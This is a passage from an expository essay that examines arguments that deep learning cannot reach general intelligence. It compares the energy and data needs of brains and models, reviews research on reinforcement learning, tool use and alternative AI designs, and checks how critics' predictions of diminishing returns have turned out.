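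We can also compare brains and chips by how many operations they perform per joule. A brain has 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses (the connections between neurons). At an average of 0.7 signals a second per synapse, it performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used fall below the lower figure, but a few reach or exceed it. He says that treating a synapse as a simple multiplication is crude, but the comparison suggests that the best chips are within a factor of about ten of the brain.

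### Studies that compared people and models

In 2024 Bill Tomlinson and colleagues estimated in *Scientific Reports* that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page than human writers. For the human figure, they counted all of an average resident's emissions during the time it takes to write a page. A follow-up in the same journal, cited in *LLM Harms* (2025), put the environmental impact of an American worker at 40 to 150 times that of a model with 70 billion parameters.

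These ratios overstate what switching to AI would save. A writer who hands a page to a chatbot still eats, heats her home and drives to work, so most of the emissions attributed to her page continue. She mainly saves the electricity her computer would have used. That may still be more energy than a chat answer uses, since a 30-watt laptop uses 3 watt-hours in six minutes, but the difference is much smaller.

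*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) found the opposite for programming contests, where coding with a language model had between 20 and 44 times the carbon footprint of coding by hand. It compared the energy used to code, test and debug by hand with the energy used for the model's queries and for the time people spent helping it. The model could not fully solve half of the problems, even with hints. Newer models fail less often, but comparing energy per answer is still of little use if the answers don't work.

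### Spreading the training over its uses

A company can train a model once and run thousands of copies of it, whereas parents have to raise every child separately. Dividing the training energy by the number of answers therefore changes the comparison with humans. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day. If a model that took 310 gigawatt-hours to train answered a billion messages a day for a year, training would add 0.85 watt-hours to each answer. If experiments raised the total to four times the energy of the final run, it would add 3.4 watt-hours.

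The 17,500 kilowatt-hours of a person's upbringing can be divided in the same way. Over a career of 80,000 working hours, they come to about 220 watt-hours per hour worked. The seven and a half minutes of typing therefore account for 27 watt-hours of upbringing, plus the 12.5 that the body uses at the time, or about 40 in total. The model uses about 3.7 watt-hours, including the experiments. So a heavily used model uses less energy per answer than a person, if its answers are as good. But if people asked it only ten million questions before its owner replaced it, training alone would use 31,000 watt-hours per answer.

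Evidence from real services suggests that running models (inference) takes more energy than training them. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* attributes up to 90 percent of a model's lifetime energy to inference, and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an older study that put the share at about three-fifths for Google's machine learning. At 90 percent, training would add 0.04 watt-hours to a short answer, and at three-fifths it would add 0.23. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used in development.

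Willison reproduces the emissions figures that the French company Mistral published for its Large 2 model. Training and 18 months of use emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as 18 billion 400-token responses at 1.14 grams each. Training therefore accounted for a small share of the model's emissions only if people used it billions of times.

### How much language a child hears

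The data comparison is harder to dismiss. Recordings in family homes suggest that children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so Voss's "few million words" covers about one year of childhood. By age ten, a child has heard 20 to 70 million. If a child hears 100 million words by early adolescence, and those words make about 130 million tokens, Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are nearly 280,000 times as many.

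Since 2023, an annual competition called BabyLM has tested how much a language model can learn from roughly as much language as a child encounters. Entrants in the main track may use up to 100 million words, a large share of them from transcribed speech and children's books, and a smaller track allows 10 million. One test, BLiMP, checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". Guessing would score 50 percent, and individual people agree with the official answers about 89 percent of the time.

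The winning model in 2023 scored about 85 percent after training on 100 million words, and a version trained on 10 million scored about 80. The winner also averaged higher across all the tests than Llama 2, a much larger model that Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens. So a neural network can learn most English grammar from no more words than a child hears.

But the winning models went through their text many times, and the tests covered little beyond grammar and simple comprehension. None of these small models can converse like a ten-year-old, let alone write software. The organisers of the second competition, in 2024, found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training, so the models needed less data partly because they used more computation on each word.

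A large language model also learns more than a child does. It learns dozens of languages and a good deal of medicine, law and programming, and nobody learns all that from 100 million words. The ratio of 280,000 therefore compares two learners that have learned very different things.

Part of the ratio is also a design choice. Jake Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), points out that the same computing budget can train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of experience or a model a hundred times smaller for much longer, and that developers prefer the smaller model. Cannell also counts human data differently, estimating that people think at about 10 tokens a second, or about 10 billion tokens in 30 years. By that count, Qwen3 still trained on 3,600 lifetimes of data.

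### Learning something new

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* bases its case on the speed of learning. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recordings of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay assumes that a professional player has practiced for 23 years, a deliberate overestimate, and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

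This calculation leaves out that the players could already see, plan and understand what a soldier or a wall is for, while AlphaStar started with no knowledge of anything outside the game. The closer comparison is how fast a model learns a new task after pretraining, and there the gap is much smaller. Recent models solve most puzzles in the first two versions of ARC-AGI from three or four examples each.

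However, what a model learns this way usually stays in the current session's text and does not change its parameters. A new employee, by contrast, remembers next month what she learned today. Developers can save notes for a model or retrain it, but both are clumsy substitutes for human memory.

Another problem raised in the essay is that some skills have little training data. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy are available, because the sessions are private, and some factory tools appear in few videos or none. If a model needed thousands of times as many examples of these skills as a person does, it could not learn them. This seems the strongest form of premise 5. It fails only to the extent that models can apply what they have learned elsewhere, as human trainees do, and how well they do this varies between tasks.

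### Evolution and eyesight

Defenders of deep learning often reply that a child doesn't start from nothing. Altman's appeal to 100 billion ancestors is one version of this argument, and Geman and colleagues' claim that brains have suitable biases is another.

Evolution can't have done what pretraining does, though, because the genome is too small to store the result. Its roughly 3 billion letters hold 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the synapses of an adult brain hold between 59 and 590 terabytes, at least 78,000 times as much. Genes can specify how the brain grows and learns, and perhaps some instincts, but they can't specify the strength of each connection. Evolution is therefore more like searching for a good network design than training on text. It also can't have prepared anyone specifically for algebra or chess, which are too recent.

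Altman's accounting also leaves out the fact that the people who "learned how to figure out science", as he put it, wrote the text that ChatGPT learned from. If the energy they used counts towards producing a human mind, it counts towards producing the model too.

The other common reply is that children take in much more than words. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. At about 3 bytes a token, Qwen3's training text also comes to around 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun concludes that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence, but the same figures undermine the claim that children learn from very little data.

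Children who are blind from birth are the best evidence against this reply. They receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason, usually with only modest delays. Most of what the eyes send is also repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. Olin-Ammentorp cites research estimating that people process only about ten bits of information a second in tasks such as speech and video games. The number of bytes in an experience is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it.

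Experiments with images and video have given mixed results. In 2024, researchers at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head, along with the words spoken around him. The network matched a word to the correct picture out of four about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This shows that a general learning method can connect some words with objects from a small part of one child's experience. In the 2024 BabyLM competition, however, no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' baseline models. Researchers still don't know how to get as much out of sensory data as children do.

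### What the brain proves

The brain shows that a physical system can learn language and reasoning from fewer than 100 million words on 20 watts, so neither trillions of words nor gigawatts are necessary. But a system that needs far more data and energy may still reach the same level. In a discussion of Cannell's essay, one reader recalled the comparison between birds and jets. Birds may travel farther on the same energy, but jets carry far more passengers and fly much faster.

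Premise 5 is therefore better evidence that something will replace deep learning than that deep learning cannot work. Estimates of how much improvement is possible differ, at least for hardware. Cannell holds that brains are already near the physical limits for ordinary computing and that chips are approaching similar limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he criticises, estimated that the brain computes half a million times less efficiently than the theoretical limit allows.

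The energy comparison also suggests a need for different hardware, while only the data comparison suggests that a better way of learning exists. Much of the brain's energy efficiency comes from storing memories in the same synapses that do the computing, whereas a chip spends energy moving parameters back and forth. No single AI processor in Olin-Ammentorp's survey holds more than 288 gigabytes. Engineers might fix this with new hardware that still runs deep networks. *Neuromorphic computing* (Dickman, 2025) describes work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere on brain-like hardware that would run AI on 20 watts. If this work succeeds, it could reduce the energy that deep learning uses without replacing it.

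### When electricity becomes the limit

Electricity is a small part of what AI costs today. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the 310 gigawatt-hours used to train Grok 4 cost between $25 million and $62 million, out of a total training cost of about $490 million. A company that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power. Dickman repeats an implausible estimate that the world's language models would need $25 trillion of electricity a year by 2027, though he adds that it is probably too high. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, $25 trillion would buy about nine times the electricity the world uses in a year.

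The consulting firm Gartner expects all data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, with 31 percent going to servers built for AI. Those servers would draw about 20 gigawatts on average, compared with about 3,200 gigawatts for world electricity use in 2024.

The growth in AI's power use is more worrying than its current level. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and that data centres' power needs have grown at a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If current trends continue, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, close to the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used on average in 2025. Starting from 20 gigawatts, power use that doubled every year would exceed the world's current electricity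 use in a little over seven years. The growth therefore has to slow within a decade, unless electricity supply expands enormously.

For now, the limit on power is mostly local. Developers often wait for a connection to the grid, and some have installed gas turbines instead. xAI started up a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days, but this caused air pollution in Memphis. By the end of the decade, training a leading model might take 10 gigawatts, more than the largest American power plant can supply. Companies could then spread the training over several sites.

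Widespread use of agents would add to the demand. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked for 20 short answers and gave coding agents ten tasks every day, this would require about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all data centres in 2026. If they each asked for five short answers a day and used no agents, it would require 0.07 gigawatts.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, argue that the exponents of the scaling laws are so small that further progress would take an unsustainable amount of energy. One objection is that part of the loss is a floor no model can beat. They reply that a model's total loss falls ever more slowly as it approaches this floor, so the exponent that matters for large models is still small. This is correct for the total loss, but it would also be true of a nearly perfect model. A small exponent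 of this kind can therefore mean that little error is left to remove.

A better estimate uses the reducible loss. Halving it would take 90 times the compute. With present chips and training methods, a run like Grok 4's would then use about 28 terawatt-hours, or 5 percent of the electricity Gartner expects data centres to use in 2026. Cutting the reducible loss tenfold would take 3 million times the compute and more than 30 times the world's annual electricity. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites a similar calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Scaling it up by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

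With present technology, there is thus enough energy for one more large increase in scale, but not for several. Further increases depend on greater energy efficiency. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, though it is unlikely to repeat that every year. Ostrovsky notes that larger models and rising demand have so far outweighed such savings.

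## Reinforcement learning, search and tools: are current systems still regression?

Since late 2024, much of the progress in language models has come from training them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, letting them reason at length before answering, and connecting them to tools such as code interpreters. Premise 1, that deep learning is regression, is correct about pretraining, but it may not describe systems with these additions.

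### Learning from checked answers

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The method starts from a pretrained model and a set of problems. The model writes several attempts at each problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each piece of code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

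In a common version called GRPO, the size of the change depends on the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

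Reinforcement learning is not regression on human data, because nobody supplies an output for the model to imitate. Expected reward is highest when all the probability is on correct answers, even ones that no person would write, whereas pretraining loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of human text. The arithmetic is still close to regression, because the update on a successful attempt has the same form as in pretraining, except that the model wrote the example and the advantage sets its weight. People also choose the problems, write the checkers and supply the text used for pretraining.

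The procedure produces some of the data that Pearl said observation alone cannot provide. When a model runs a program it has written and the tests fail, the result follows from its own action. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as a form of experimental signal. The signal covers only what the model can try out, so the model learns much more about programs than about storms.

### Reasoning before the answer

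A reasoning model writes out its working before answering, which lets it use more computation on harder problems. The checker tests only the final answer, but training reinforces whatever working led to correct ones, which may include trying another method or going back to fix a mistake. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used this method on a pretrained model without first showing it worked solutions. The model's success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and its working became much longer.

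Each pass through the network estimates a distribution over the next token, so the network is still the same kind of fitted function. But the system runs this function thousands of times, with earlier output influencing later passes, and no training example specifies what the intermediate reasoning should contain. Each pass can accurately be called regression, but we can infer little from that about what the whole sequence of passes can compute.

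### Tools

To use a tool, the model writes a command in an agreed format. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model asked for 4357 + 8936 can write a line of Python and copy the result. To use a proof checker such as Lean, the model writes a proof in a formal language. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, and otherwise returns an error message that the model can use in its next attempt.

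Python calculates a sum rather than predicting it, and a proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the network that wrote it is unreliable. Zhao writes that language models cannot prove theorems, because proof demands a certainty that statistical approximation cannot give. This may be true of a network alone, but a network with a proof checker can propose a proof and rely on the checker to verify it. The network must also translate the problem correctly, since a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless, and this step still depends on what the network learned from examples.

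### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pretrained models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The reinforcement learning versions did better on a single attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts than its reinforcement learning version. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

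Suppose a pretrained model solves each of ten problems on 5 percent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. Its accuracy has risen from 5 to 70 percent, but with 128 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model would probably have solved all ten.

Theory explains part of this. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, with some strength β. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y and r(y) is its reward, the best possible solution under this penalty is

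π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 22,000, so a probability of 1 percent becomes about 99.6 percent. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, because this kind of reinforcement learning can only reweight answers the model could already give. In this ideal solution, however, the probability of a correct answer does not fall on any problem, so the formula does not explain why pass@k falls. The fall must come from how training and generalisation work in practice.

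*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. When the reasoning also had to be correct, reinforcement learning improved results at every k. But luck probably does not explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read a pretrained model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had occasionally solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24. They also found the same crossover in programming, where it is hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

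Luck helps even less in tasks with many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of open models, each a pretrained model and the version finished with further training, on three sets of tasks that require several rounds of tool use. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the pretrained version of Gemma 4 31B completed over 85 percent of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the finished version completed 56 percent. The finished version was more consistent, always completing 26 percent of tasks, compared with 0 percent for the pretrained version. In 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and task set, extra attempts helped the finished model less than the pretrained one. However, the main comparison switched off long reasoning in the finished models, which removes much of what reinforcement learning is meant to improve.

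The best evidence on the other side comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, in which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming syntax for Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots, and wrote new puzzles in it. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.025 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1 percent of the time for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100 percent.

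*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that sufficiently detailed and accurate rewards can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. In another family of tasks, however, the models of Sun and colleagues could extend and combine what they had learned but kept failing on problems that needed a different approach altogether. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical generalisation, accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings.

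Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest why the experiments gave conflicting results. They pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct. On problems within that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percent. Training on much harder problems helped little. Reinforcement learning also failed to transfer skills to a new kind of story when such stories made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data, but it succeeded when they made up 1 percent.

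Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model can already do. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained models to solve equations in a disguised number system by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model that knew both methods reached at least 95 percent, because it had learned when to use each. The models with one method levelled off at about 60 and 50 percent, and neither developed the method it lacked. Even knowing every step may not be enough. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models that could reliably carry out each step separately sometimes learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps fixed this.

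Cai and colleagues used a similar remedy on real mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the pretrained models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The model learned new methods through regression on the teacher's solutions, and reinforcement learning then made its use of them dependable.

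Neither outcome of this dispute supports the claim that deep learning cannot work in principle. If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, then regression on text had already produced them, including the ability to find valid solutions to hard problems. If it creates new abilities, current systems are more than regression on human data. The dispute matters more for how much further progress will cost, because a method that only amplifies existing abilities will run out of abilities to amplify.

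### What more compute buys

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord used two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. He estimated that raising the AIME score from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times as much inference compute, the computation spent on answering, while the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training.

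Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute. If it takes 1 percent of the total, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent. If it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI said in 2025 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining, so the period when such increases added little to the total may be over. Ord estimated that another gain the size of a step between GPT generations would take about a million times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

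He also explained why the method is so inefficient. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time gets an average of only 0.08 bits per attempt. Pretraining corrects the model at every token. Ord estimated that the method provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

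One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* complained that most of what a model learns from text is worthless. A pass or fail result, however, concerns the ability that developers want. Partial credit also adds information, as it did in the Manufactoria experiment. Ord's 10,000-fold figure comes from early charts of one model's scores on one exam. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), spent more than 400,000 processor-hours comparing training recipes. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, and they could use the early part of a run to predict performance up to 100,000 processor-hours. Some recipes raised the level at which the curve flattened. Better methods can therefore improve the returns, but the curves did flatten, which supports Ord's view that scaling up one recipe will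 not keep producing worthwhile gains for long.

Inference compute seems to give better returns, but it adds to the cost of every answer. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues let a model make up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults. The share it fixed at least once rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. Software tests can identify the successful attempt. On tasks without an automatic checker, voting among the answers or scoring them with another model stopped helping after several hundred attempts.

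Developers can avoid running an expensive model repeatedly by training a new model on the solutions it found. This is called distillation, and it is plain regression on machine-written text. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its pretrained base at every number of attempts k, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Progress where answers can be checked

Zhao argues that the feedback a task provides predicts progress better than model size or choice of algorithm. The paper ranks tasks in five levels.

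| Level | Feedback | Example | Expected result of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing separates right from wrong | A measure that people have gamed completely | No progress |
| 1 | The target shifts in response to the learner | A ranking algorithm that its users try to game | Unstable |
| 2 | Informative but noisy | Spam detection | Depends on the amount of data |
| 3 | Mistakes show up eventually, but nothing confirms success | Program testing | Improvement without confirmation |
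| 4 | A program can check every output at once | Compiling code, checking proofs | Predictable progress |

On this account, models do well at code because a compiler can locate an error on a particular line and a function that works in one program usually works in another. Zhao holds that reinforcement learning scales poorly, but argues that reasoning models succeed because they all start from supervised pretraining and recreate level 4 feedback with compilers, tests and similar checkers.

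METR's finding that recent gains are largest on tasks a program can score fits this ranking. Translation and conversation fit less well, because they also improved steadily with scale even though no program can verify them. Pretraining gives a signal at every token whether or not anyone can check the result, so abundant feedback may matter as much as checkable feedback. Zhao says the theory would be in doubt if tasks at higher levels did not systematically scale more predictably than those at lower levels. If the theory is right, the limit comes from the tasks and would apply to other ways of learning too.

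### What critics would build instead

Yann LeCun wants machines to learn world models, which predict how an action will change a situation, so that they can plan by comparing the predicted outcomes of different actions. His design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that his start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. The best-known JEPA result is Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could direct a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings, succeeding 65 to 80 percent of the time.

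V-JEPA 2 achieved a good result from very little robot data, though on a simple task. But it is itself a deep network that learned by minimising prediction error, so LeCun's objection is to what language models predict, not to regression. Language models may also form world models. A small GPT trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Another model gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but its internal map contained many impossible streets.

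Gary Marcus favours neuro-symbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit rules and symbols. Such systems have had their best results in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model that suggests constructions with a rule-based engine that makes deductions from them, and it solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. Together with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, it scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 olympiad, a silver-medal result. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote proofs in ordinary language and each scored 35 points, enough for gold.

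The start-up Unreasonable Labs uses a neuro-symbolic system to generate scientific ideas. According to the company, the system proposed a successful design for a strong, light and flexible sheet based on butterfly wings. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, they got something similar, though they say they are not qualified to judge it.

François Chollet prefers program synthesis, in which a neural network guides the search for a short program that reproduces the examples. This responds to premise 3, because a correct program works on inputs of any size. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and used the examples to select among them. This solved half of the puzzles in a public set. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve repeatedly has language models modify a program and keeps the versions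 that score best. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 requires.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", raised a different objection in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models imitate what people would say, while an intelligent agent has goals and learns from what happens when it acts. Once trained, a model does not learn when an outcome differs from what it predicted. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver called for agents that learn continually from their own actions, with rewards from the world instead of from human judgement.

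The best-known success of this approach is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat the leading program Stockfish. In 2023 researchers reported that a system called Dreamer had learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Both could practise in a simulated world that can be restarted as often as needed, which most real work does not allow. Transformer reports that Silver has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that will pursue the approach but has no product yet.

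### Concession or extension

In July 2025 Marcus wrote that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neuro-symbolic AI. Critics had long said that a fitted curve cannot calculate or check results reliably, and developers then connected their models to programs that can. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about 25 percent without tools and about 39 percent with them. The gain from tools is a reasonable point against the idea that pretraining on more text would be enough.

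Proponents of deep learning answer that most of the additions are further training of the same network, which learns by gradient descent when to reason and which tool to use. Python and Lean don't contain the solution to the particular problem, and mathematicians use them too. The additions also depend on a strong pretrained model. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) says this kind of reinforcement learning is unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2.

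Experiments could distinguish between the two readings by varying the network and the tools separately. If the tools account for most of the performance, a weak network with good tools should do nearly as well as a strong network with the same tools. The olympiad results suggest that the tools matter less than that, at least in mathematics, because the 2025 models used no formal checker during the contest and still did better than the 2024 systems. Their developers may still have used such checkers in training.

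Progress on tasks that no program can check would be more informative. If reinforcement learning teaches general ways of solving problems, gains in mathematics and programming should carry over to tasks such as judging an argument or designing a study. If it mainly strengthens answers that a checker can reward, the gap in performance between checkable and uncheckable tasks should widen. METR's November results, in which models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, favour the critics on this point.

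Qu proposes measuring, before reinforcement learning begins, how often a model produces complete solutions and how well it performs each step separately. If the model later solved problems for which it had produced no complete solutions and could not perform the steps, amplification of existing abilities could not explain the result. Most experiments of this kind have used small models, because the companies with the largest models rarely release the pretrained versions.

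*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* predicts that models trained to predict their data will barely improve at new games at least as complex as chess, even as their scores on ordinary benchmarks rise. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 count against a broad version of this prediction, but those games are simpler than chess, and the models that play them have had much more than pretraining. A fair test would use new games at least as complex as chess and score each model before and after reinforcement learning.

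## Predictions of diminishing returns and how they came out

Critics and supporters of scaling have made predictions for years, and many are now old enough to check. Critics usually predicted diminishing returns, which could mean either that pretraining would stall, with larger models trained on more text hardly improving, or that AI progress as a whole would stall. Pretraining could stall while progress continued if developers found other ways to improve their models.

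### What critics predicted

Marcus has been the most persistent critic. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) lists ten weaknesses, including deep learning's need for huge amounts of data and its difficulty in telling causes from correlations. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. The prediction is hard to test because it is hedged and gives no date for reaching the wall.

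In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued that the scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, and that predicting words was not the same as understanding them. He thought the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". His evidence was that models even larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described a contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon for every game, in which a program built on explicit symbols had beaten the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

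Supporters of deep learning responded with ridicule. Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025) that Sam Altman had asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic" and that LeCun had joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either.

OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after Marcus's essay. GPT-4 is a good test of the prediction because it was mainly a pretrained model. It scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 70 percent for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI attributed its exam results mostly to pretraining, not to the later training on human feedback, in its technical report. Returns from pretraining were therefore still large in 2022, including on reasoning.

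Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to general intelligence. The essay does argue that, and nothing since has refuted it. But "already approaching" was a claim about the near future, and he was wrong about that.

Some of his later predictions were more accurate. In March 2024 he predicted seven to ten GPT-4-level models that year, a price war, no reliable cure for hallucinations, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Most of this came true. But he also predicted no massive advance, and OpenAI announced o1 and o3 before the end of the year.

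When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". But it was a normal improvement over GPT-4 as measured by METR's time horizon. Epoch AI found that the horizon grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

In December 2024 Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI systems would be unable to do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

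Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, published *AI scaling myths* in June 2024, subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." They argued that developers were running out of high-quality text and that commercial pressure favoured smaller models, and concluded that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Because the claim is about scaling alone, it allows for rapid progress by other means.

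### The AAAI survey

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that most researchers agree with them. In it, 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. According to The Decoder, the survey had 475 participants, 67 percent of them from academia. It accompanied a report that 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

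News reports narrowed the question, which asked about "current AI approaches." Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said that respondents doubted the scaling of large language models, and TechSpot said they doubted adding computing power and data to current models. The original phrase could also include reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which were new at the time, so the answers do not show whether respondents doubted only pretraining or everything developers were doing.

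The 76 percent may not be a share of all 475 participants either, because respondents chose which parts of the survey to answer. AAAI (2025) warns of the resulting bias in its chapter on robots and other embodied systems, where only 31 percent answered the questions. For the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 36 percent did. If a third of participants answered the question about AGI, the 76 percent represents about 120 people.

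The survey is still good evidence that many academic researchers thought something was missing. But it included no date, so respondents who expected another decade of fast progress could have given the same answer as those who expected progress to stop.

### What supporters predicted

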